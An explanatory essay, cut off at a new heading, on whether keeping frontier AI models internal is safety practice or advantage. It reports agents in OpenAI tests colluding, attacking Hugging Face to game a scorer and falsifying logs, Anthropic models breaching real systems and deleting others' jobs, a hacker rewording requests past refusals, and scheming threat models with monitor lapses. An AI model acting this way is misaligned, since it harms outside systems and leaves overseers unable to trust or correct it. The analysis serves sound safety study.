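# Keeping frontier AI models for internal use: safety practice or private advantage?

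## What does it mean to keep a frontier model for internal use?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies train such models, and most of what the public knows about them comes from the versions on sale. The companies keep some of their strongest models internal, and staff use them to write software, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. Some observers see this as responsible caution with a dangerous technology, while others see a small group of people keeping a powerful tool to themselves.

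*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills's sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything the public could use. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, because researchers had found them difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. One idea, also summarised in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, was to keep the models internal and give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

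The Axios story relies on "more than two dozen" people, none of whom Mills names. A reader cannot tell how senior they are or how many of their colleagues agree with them. Business Today and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* retell the story without sources of their own. There is stronger evidence that powerful unreleased models exist, since people at both companies have published mathematics done with them.

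An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson rejected a premise of the debate, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models as well as what it releases. Neither statement, as Mills quoted it, denied that the debate had taken place.

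### From an idle model to general release

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. Some developers, many of them in China, publish theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models private and let customers send requests to models running on computers the companies control. Releasing such a model means opening a service, and the company can choose how many people may use it and whether to offer all of the model's abilities or only some.

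Withholding a trained model means deciding not to make it generally available, whether or not the developer uses it internally. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was withholding two models but planned to use only one of them widely inside the company. That August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), one of its periodic accounts of the risks of its models, including some unreleased ones. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic did not expect to deploy Model 1 widely, either inside the company or outside. Its staff were already using Model 2 "heavily" for coding and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Customers can buy neither model, but the difference matters inside Anthropic because a model that works on the company's code every day can speed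 up that work and can also damage the code. Anthropic has a process for reviewing trained models before internal use, separate from any decision to sell them.

A developer can leave a model idle or allow one of several levels of access to it. Under exclusive use, only the developer can use the model. Under partner access, the developer lets chosen outside organisations use an unreleased model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. A safeguarded version is available to a wider public, but the developer blocks some requests or passes them to a weaker model. General release makes a model available to any customer or member of the public, usually as a paid service.

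The last two overlap. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its generally released models ship with safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that check what passes between the user and the model. Outside organisations test some of its models before release with the safeguards against computer hacking reduced. One model can therefore exist in two forms at once, one with safeguards for customers and one with weaker safeguards for testers or staff, so saying that a company has "released" a model doesn't specify which form the public received.

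A company can also delay training a model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next frontier model (the long first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of data) from November 2026 to January. It wanted to improve the protection of its model weights and its methods for making models behave as intended first. The delay leaves everyone without the new model for a while, including Anthropic, whereas a company that withholds a finished model can still use it itself. A company can present either choice to the public as restraint.

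### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers use the term internal deployment in two ways, and the choice of definition determines which models a law or disclosure rule would cover. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". The study then considers only highly advanced systems with broad abilities, because a small specialised tool used inside a company rarely threatens anyone.

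In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", even if outsiders can use the same model. They define these tasks as work that materially shapes the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. Privileged tasks include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the core systems on which all of this depends.

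The two definitions differ on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which customers use to write their own software. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's disclosure that its research team also used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for a Codex release. If the researchers used the same Codex that customers had, Stix and colleagues would not call this internal deployment, because the tool was on sale. Charnock and colleagues would, because a model that debugs a training run helps make its successor. They would not apply the term to an unreleased model used only to answer staff questions about holiday leave, though it would fit Stix and colleagues' definition.

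Charnock and colleagues argue that, for most concerns about internal use, it does not matter whether outsiders also have access to the model. In either case, a regulator would want to know how much the developer lets the model do unsupervised and what would prevent an accident. Charnock and colleagues propose a separate term, "unreleased models", for models available only or almost only to the developer, and they acknowledge that these raise problems of their own. Outsiders can hardly judge what the strongest unreleased model can do, so they can hardly judge what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

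Their argument seems right about accidents. Under the narrower definition, a model stops being internally deployed on the day it goes on sale, even though the developer's own use of it hasn't changed. Read strictly, that definition would also exclude a model as soon as the developer lent it to a single partner. But the other complaint about withholding is mainly about exclusivity, because a company gains far less over its rivals from a tool they can rent than from one they cannot get at all.

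Internal deployment, in the broad sense, is a company's use of its own model for its own work. Exclusive use is internal deployment of a model that nobody outside the company can use. In the example above, Codex and Model 2 are both deployed internally, but only Model 2 is in exclusive use.

### Why a model stays inside before it goes on sale

Every model spends some time with its developer before customers can use it, usually for ordinary reasons. There is little public evidence on how long this period lasts. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. They date the public availability of Voice Engine, an OpenAI model that generates speech, to early 2024, though OpenAI had finished it in late 2022. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT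 came out.

Developers spend much of that time testing the model. They run formal evaluations, and they also learn what the model can do by using it in their own work, which the software industry calls dogfooding. Stix and colleagues point out that staff may discover harmful abilities as well as useful ones this way, so everyday use and testing are hard to separate.

Adding safeguards also takes time. A company can start using a model internally at any stage of its safety work, including before it has added the restrictions that customers will face. OpenAI used an early version of Voice Engine for safety research and to work out which safeguards the model needed. Researchers also keep some variants that no company would sell, such as "helpful-only" models, which are useful for experiments because they comply with every request, including harmful ones.

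Running costs are another reason to keep a model internal. Each answer uses computing power that the company could use for training or its own research, and a very large model may be too expensive for most buyers. This matters more for some models than for others. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate from the International AI Safety Report that a single query to GPT-4 cost only a few cents once OpenAI had paid for the training, which made it cheap to serve many people. Anthropic, by contrast, planned to charge its partners five times as much for Mythos as for Opus, the model before it, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. Price is an imperfect guide to cost, but a gap that large suggests that expense could keep some models off the mass market.

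Some models were never products. Meta built TestGen-LLM to write software tests for Instagram and Facebook. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" that it does not intend to release.

Some reasons for keeping a model internal apply only until it is ready for release. Testing ends, engineers finish the safeguards, and running costs usually fall. If a strong general-purpose model is still internal after that, the reason must be its danger or its value to the people who have it. At least one company appears to have planned from the start to keep its models internal for a long time. Safe Superintelligence describes its only intended product as a safe superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, and Stix and colleagues infer that every earlier model it builds will very likely remain in-house.

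### GPT-2, and the cases of 2026

When OpenAI finished training its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it at first declared the model too dangerous to release. According to Mint, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-2 later that year, and much stronger models followed without catastrophe. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and in April 2026 he gave a similar warning about its model Mythos. Mint noted that Anthropic had built the model, run the tests and stood to benefit from the impression they made, but thought Amodei might be right this time.

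The two episodes differ in what the developer could do with the model while withholding it. GPT-2 could continue a passage of text, often plausibly, and was of little use for OpenAI's own engineering. Withholding it brought the company publicity and some time to think, but did not add to its research capacity. The models that companies withheld in 2026 could write code and do research, so developers could use them in their own work from the first day.

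Most of the public evidence on withholding comes from these events of 2026:

- 7 April: Anthropic holds Claude Mythos Preview back from general release and shares it with chosen partners, as Mint reported.
- July: OpenAI discloses that agents running on an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu, in 虎嗅网's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026).
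- 14 August: Anthropic discloses Model 2 in its risk report and says that it has no plans to release it.
- Mid-August: Axios reports that OpenAI is slowing the release of its Astra model because it cannot rule out critical hacking abilities.
- 6 October: OpenAI publishes 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, by 虎嗅网's count.
- November: Anthropic puts off until January the pre-training that it had planned for this month.
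- 20 November: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, made with an unreleased version of Claude.
- 24 November: Mills reports the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over keeping future frontier models internal.
- By 26 November: OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi, in *AI #196*, noted.

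## What does holding a model back protect against?

The main argument for withholding concerns computer security. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to the people who run the software and to anyone who wants to break into it. If the developer gives the model to the defenders first, they can repair the flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic relied on this argument in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. People who worry about biological weapons also argue for withholding, but a delay does much less good there, because nobody can repair a human body the way a programmer repairs code.

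### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how the company decided to hold the model back. Early in training, there were signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely, to make sure that it would not damage the company's own systems. Internal use began on 24 February. In tests, the model then found and exploited "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, without human help. Anthropic gave these hacking abilities as the main reason for its decision of 7 April. According to a footnote, the decision was not required by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models.

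On the same day, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which chosen partners use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, with over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected others to gain these abilities too, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and that defenders had to act before then.

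Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave a second reason for waiting. No company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos, and Anthropic said it would release models of this class once it had built such safeguards. The delay was therefore meant to give defenders time to patch and Anthropic time to work on safeguards. Some outsiders found this persuasive. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, written on the day of the announcement, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepted the restriction.

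### How a head start works

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner would forbid. One working exploit may be enough, and the attacker needs nobody's cooperation.

Defenders have more to do than attackers. They find a flaw, check that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who write a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch, and their machines remain open to attack until they do. To leave time for this, researchers by convention keep a flaw secret for 90 days after finding it, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, if that is sooner.

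If attackers and defenders get a powerful model on the same day, attackers can easily finish first because defenders have more steps to complete. Withholding the model keeps it from most attackers while defenders do that work, but this helps only if defenders have the model, or something close to it, during the delay. A company that kept the model to itself and scanned only its own software would do very little to protect anyone else.

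### Did Anthropic exaggerate the danger?

Security writer Bruce Schneier thought the announcement was mostly publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Because Anthropic stood to gain from the alarm, tests by outsiders are stronger evidence here than its own.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and had access to Mythos. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task tests a specific skill in isolation, whereas a real attack requires combining many skills.

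AISI's second test was therefore a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later results with a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

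These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no defenders watching for intruders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attack began with the model already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Anthropic tested how well its models write exploits by giving each one five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos produced a working exploit in 181 of its 250 trials, and Opus 4.6 in two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) points out that every trial started from a crash someone had already found, that Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections, and that nobody outside the company has repeated the test.

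Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tries to settle the dispute by separating exploit writing from finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). It could not show a comparable jump in finding flaws. Anthropic's partners reported far more flaws after April, but Anthropic had given them up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

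Schneier has a point about finding flaws, though Epoch AI thinks Mythos raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. The evidence is against him on writing exploits. This difference strengthens the case for withholding the model, since attackers need exploits, while defenders can often repair a flaw without one. But it also means some of what Glasswing achieved came from money and attention, and Anthropic could have paid for large-scale scanning with models that were already on sale.

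### How long does the head start last?

The value of a delay depends on its length, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a withheld model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders learn of all of them on the first day and fix 150 a month. At some point a rival releases an equally good model, and attackers start to use it.

| Rival matches the model after | Flaws fixed by then | Flaws left for attackers |
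|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 300 | 700 |
| 4 months | 600 | 400 |
| 6 months | 900 | 100 |

Defenders would finish about two thirds of the way through the seventh month. The example favors defenders because it assumes that every user installs each patch at once and that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. It also counts all flaws equally, although an attacker who finds the right one may not need the other 99.

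The rivals that matter most here are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far they lag behind closed models on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. With a lag of four to seven months, between 0 and 400 of the 1,000 flaws would be left, so the lower two rows of the table are the realistic ones.

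That lag was measured against earlier models, and AISI warns that it does not predict when an open model will match Mythos. It could take longer. If open models keep to their old pace, Epoch AI's seven months would come on top of the usual lag, and a match would arrive 11 to 14 months after April 2026. This is only a rough guess, because it adds two uncertain figures from different tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, is consistent with it. In July, three months after Mythos became public knowledge, the evaluation found the new Chinese model Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking.

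Closed rivals caught up much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos and finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos that AISI tested. Epoch AI considers the version that Glasswing partners received much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Even so, a head start over GPT-5.5 amounted to weeks, and no catastrophe followed that model's launch.

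A closed rival model is less dangerous than an open one because its developer can refuse requests and ban users, though these controls can be weak. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a modestly skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was running an authorised security test. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on.

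Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their computer systems. He is probably right that nobody can keep the models from bad actors permanently, but the case for Glasswing never depended on that. Delaying their access allows more time to secure systems.

### What defenders did with the time

The results depend a good deal on who owns the code. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can assign its own engineers to fix it.

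Patching went more slowly for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

In October Anthropic published a larger count. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the partner data came from only 33 organisations and that developers had released over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, about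 7% of the total had been fixed. Even if all of those were serious flaws, more than two thirds of the serious ones would still have been open. Anthropic believes that a fuller survey would show at least five times the impact, but outsiders cannot check this.

Outsiders can follow the open-source work more closely, because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of it. These are the figures for 2 November, which cover Mythos and other Claude models and flaws of every severity:

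- The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws.
- Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real.
- Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them sent directly, without that outside review.
- Maintainers had patched 629.

The dashboard listed 97 patches on 22 May, so maintainers had fixed about 100 flaws a month since then. That is slower than the 150 a month in the invented example, and the backlog is several times larger. At that pace, clearing the remaining reports would take nearly four years. The true position is probably somewhat better, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, many of the reports are recent, and some will turn out to be false alarms or trivial. Help Net Security found that Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 flaws in an earlier batch of 27 published ones. Mythos had rated eight of the 27 critical, and outside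 reviewers upheld only one of those ratings.

The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, just 15 more than in September. That count is narrower than the dashboard's 629, but one maintainer's experience supports VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 were not security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

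Mozilla's experience suggests that the head start greatly helped organisations with their own engineers. Much open-source software has too few people to check reports and write patches, and a longer delay won't help much unless somebody pays for more of them. Anthropic seems to agree. When it enlarged the programme in June, it promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to move its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed.

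### Why biological weapons are different

People worry that a model could guide someone through making a dangerous virus or toxin, including steps that now take years of training. Defenders cannot simply use the same model to list the human body's weaknesses and then repair them. A new vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

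In terms of the invented example, the number of fixes each month is close to zero. If a rival matches the model after six months, the world is nearly as exposed as it was on the first day. Postponing the danger has some value, but the delay has barely reduced it. The delay does more good if people use the time to prepare, for instance by getting companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or by improving the model's safeguards.

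Withholding a model because of biology therefore has no obvious end date. A developer worried about hacking can say it will release the model once the worst flaws are patched, but one worried about a pandemic has to wait until it trusts its safeguards, or keep the model's biological abilities from the public indefinitely. It may not have to withhold the whole model, though. Ordinary security work looks much like hacking, as Uren's case shows, but few customers have a legitimate need for help with dangerous viruses. Blocking those requests would probably harm the public less than blocking help with security flaws.

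Biology was not the main reason Anthropic withheld Mythos. Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapon would remain low, "with substantial uncertainty", even if it released the model to everyone. For known kinds of weapon, it called the risk very low but not negligible, given its precautions. It might judge the risk of a more capable model differently. AISI's figure of four to seven months would not show how much time was available in that case, because AISI tested only hacking and says its results cannot be extended to other abilities.

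### Why release is hard to undo

Advocates of withholding also point out that a developer can still release a withheld model later, but may be unable to undo a release. This is clearest when the weights are published, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines, where nobody can monitor it. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

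A company that sells access and keeps the weights can shut the service down, but customers keep whatever they got from the model while it was running, including any exploits an attacker obtained. A rival may keep something more useful, a copy of the model's abilities made through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but it need not have the original's safeguards, and closing the rival's account does not erase it. If the rival then publishes the copy's weights, some of the withheld ability becomes available to everyone.

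If a developer keeps a model for its own use, outsiders never see enough of its answers to train their own models on them. Giving partners access creates a small risk of this. General release lets anyone willing to pay try it, although the developer can watch for suspicious traffic and limit how much each customer may ask. This is a reason to withhold a model even when the developer expects few customers to misuse it directly.

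Withholding a model offers less protection against theft. The weights are still on the developer's computers, and a thief who copied them would face none of the checks that customers do. An unreleased model may even be a more attractive target, because a thief cannot pay to use it instead. Anthropic put off training its next frontier model partly to improve the security of its weights.

Intruders can also gain access to a model without stealing it, by taking over an authorised user's account. Sharing the model with partner organisations gives defenders a head start, but each partner adds employees and contractors whose passwords could leak. If only the developer uses the model, there are fewer accounts to protect, but intruders could still take over one of the developer's own.

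None of this makes release safer, because a company that sells access to a closed model has the same weights to guard and many more accounts to monitor. But a developer that says it is withholding a model because the model is dangerous has to guard against both theft and accidents in its own use, as OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face break-in in July.

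## Is a model safe when only its developer uses it?

Withholding a model from customers still leaves the developer's own staff and computers exposed to whatever it does, along with anyone whose systems those computers can reach. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. At the time, most companies' safety policies concentrated on testing a model before its public release, and METR argued that such tests come too late.

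A powerful AI model can hurt outsiders as soon as it exists, even if only its developer uses it. Thieves may copy the weights, an employee may use the model for private ends, or an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) may do damage that nobody asked for, even during training. In most industries, companies test a product before selling it because the buyer runs most of the risk. A car with bad brakes, for example, hurts nobody while it sits unsold in the factory. But an AI model tested only just before release could already have caused harm in the preceding months.

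METR still wanted companies to test models before release, because those tests catch dangers that come from customers. It also wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, and to secure each model's weights before training a stronger one. Society already expects such precautions of laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. METR also objected to secrecy, because a company that secretly trains and uses a powerful model exposes the public to a risk it doesn't know about and hasn't agreed to.

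Stix and colleagues apply the argument to a company's own research. They describe a "scheming" model, one that covertly and strategically pursues ends its developers would reject. Staff who have not noticed the problem might assign such a model to help build its successor, or even to replace safety researchers. That work would give the model access to more computing power and data, and more chances to act unseen, even if no customer ever used it.

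On the day it withheld Mythos Preview, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which considers six ways the model could do serious harm from inside a company. It could deliberately do safety research badly, either in general or on chosen projects. It could plant flaws in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt the data used to train them. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. Anthropic left out dangers from outside use because the model was not on general sale. It judged the remaining risk very low, but higher than for previous models. All six dangers could arise from Anthropic's own use, so withholding the model did nothing to reduce them.

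### Why internal use can be riskier than public use

A customer's agent usually works on the customer's own files. Inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview worked on research, model training, security and safeguards, often as an autonomous agent and sometimes with little human involvement. It could not change who had access to which systems, but Anthropic acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to attempt most of the harmful actions on the company's list. Anthropic therefore could not rely on limited permissions to prevent them.

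Staff also often use models with fewer safeguards than customers get. This is useful in testing, because a filter that blocks dangerous answers also hides what the model can do. But exceptions for internal use can spread to people they were never meant for. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one case from the August risk report. For eleven months, a setting intended only for internal use switched off the biological weapons filters for about 50,000 outside contractors, who were giving Anthropic feedback on its models. It also kept their conversations out of the company's review systems. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it now thought similar gaps were more likely to exist.

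When only the developer uses a model, there are no outside users to report its faults. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview had no dangerous hidden aims partly from its experience with earlier models. It had seen no warning signs after releasing them, and would have expected some if they had been pursuing harmful goals. A model that is never released provides no such evidence about itself.

The review before internal use cannot fully make up for this. According to thezvi, Anthropic first let staff use Model 2 only in places with better controls, which was a sensible precaution. But reviews before internal use are much shorter than those before public release, and they rely mostly on evidence from older checkpoints. Employees may therefore give a model sensitive work when the company knows less about the model than it would before releasing it publicly.

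### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by launching tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had impossible problems and looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had not included in its version of the test.

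OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how AI agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The agents later gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

An unreleased model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, did not intend it for public use, and gave only a small number of staff access. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model customers could buy, did a smaller part with reduced safeguards.

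The attack happened even though OpenAI was withholding the main model. The safeguards that customers get might have prevented it. In a later test, OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into the computers around them. That figure is OpenAI's own, and METR did not set out to verify the company's claims. The result also doesn't show that OpenAI should have released the model, because a hostile customer could have tried to get around the safeguards and then deliberately directed the agents at a target.

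The attack only partly fits the scenario that Stix and colleagues describe. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and there is no sign that they shared a longer-term aim. But they did study how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That percentage is approximate, because two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI to investigate, and the AI agents they relied on heavily to read the material were often unreliable. Still, any falsification matters to a company that plans to catch a scheming model by reading its records.

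Part of the problem also began in training. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the unreleased model had rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems, and that these attempts became more common during the run. METR had warned early on about models still in training, and in this case it was right.

### Test breaches and unmonitored agents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

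The incidents involved three models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, wrongly concluded that it wasn't, and published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. Only the research model was clearly unreleased, since Opus 4.7 is a commercial model and Anthropic had published a system card for Mythos 5.

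Keeping all three models from the public would not have prevented the breaches, which happened in the developer's own tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the breaches. The company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and it found no model pursuing a goal of its own. That assessment seems fair for most of the incidents, given what the models had been told. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that the systems belonged to a real company.

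Another incident happened during ordinary internal work, according to thezvi's summary of the August risk report. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents. Because of old instructions, these ran without monitoring or the usual requests for permission. An agent then deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident, before staff noticed and shut it down.

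The account does not name the model, so it may or may not have been released. Withholding it from the public could not have prevented the incident, because an employee was using it for the company's own work. The harm also did not depend on the model scheming. Anthropic's assessment of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, and thezvi objects that this leaves out much of what goes wrong.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. This count cannot show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published how many tasks they completed without trouble.

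### Fewer users, better records and an off switch

Supporters of internal use can reply that it is still much easier to control than public use. A company has fewer employees than customers, and it knows who its employees are. It can record what the model does and stop using it without cutting off paying customers.

This is partly right, and the 2026 incidents offer some support. OpenAI's records let METR study more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI also locked away the weights of the model responsible, which it could not have done if it had published them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, and contained the problem within 90 minutes.

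But the number of users is a poor guide to how much a model does. Only a few people at OpenAI used the research model, yet hundreds of agents joined the attack. The contractors at Anthropic were not supposed to have access to Mythos Preview, but for about two weeks they could use it without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip.

Records help only if somebody reads them in time. OpenAI had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, and nobody noticed it until the review in July. Anthropic has since described its monitoring of internal use in more detail. Automated monitors cover a large share of agents' work, though some internal use is still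 unmonitored. The monitors send the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week, according to thezvi.

The off switch depends on people as well. OpenAI had several chances to use it, as the company's own account shows:

- Late May: an internal team notices an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test, and those on call advise that the test need not stop.
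- 5 July: after an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised system offline. It resumes hacking tests two days later.
- 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face, which discloses the attack on 16 July.
- 19 July: another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. The next day it connects them to the attack.
- 25 July: OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model.
- 29 July: it shuts down one more checkpoint from the same family of models.

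Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI could have stopped the June test immediately, but the staff who saw the alert did not recognise how serious it was. After the alert on 19 July, the company took ten days to shut down every relevant version of the model. It has since tightened its rules, and staff must now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish a false alarm within 30 minutes.

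A company that sells access to a closed model can still shut it down, though its customers will complain. Being able to shut a model down is therefore a much stronger argument against publishing its weights than against selling it as a supervised service.

### What the companies paused

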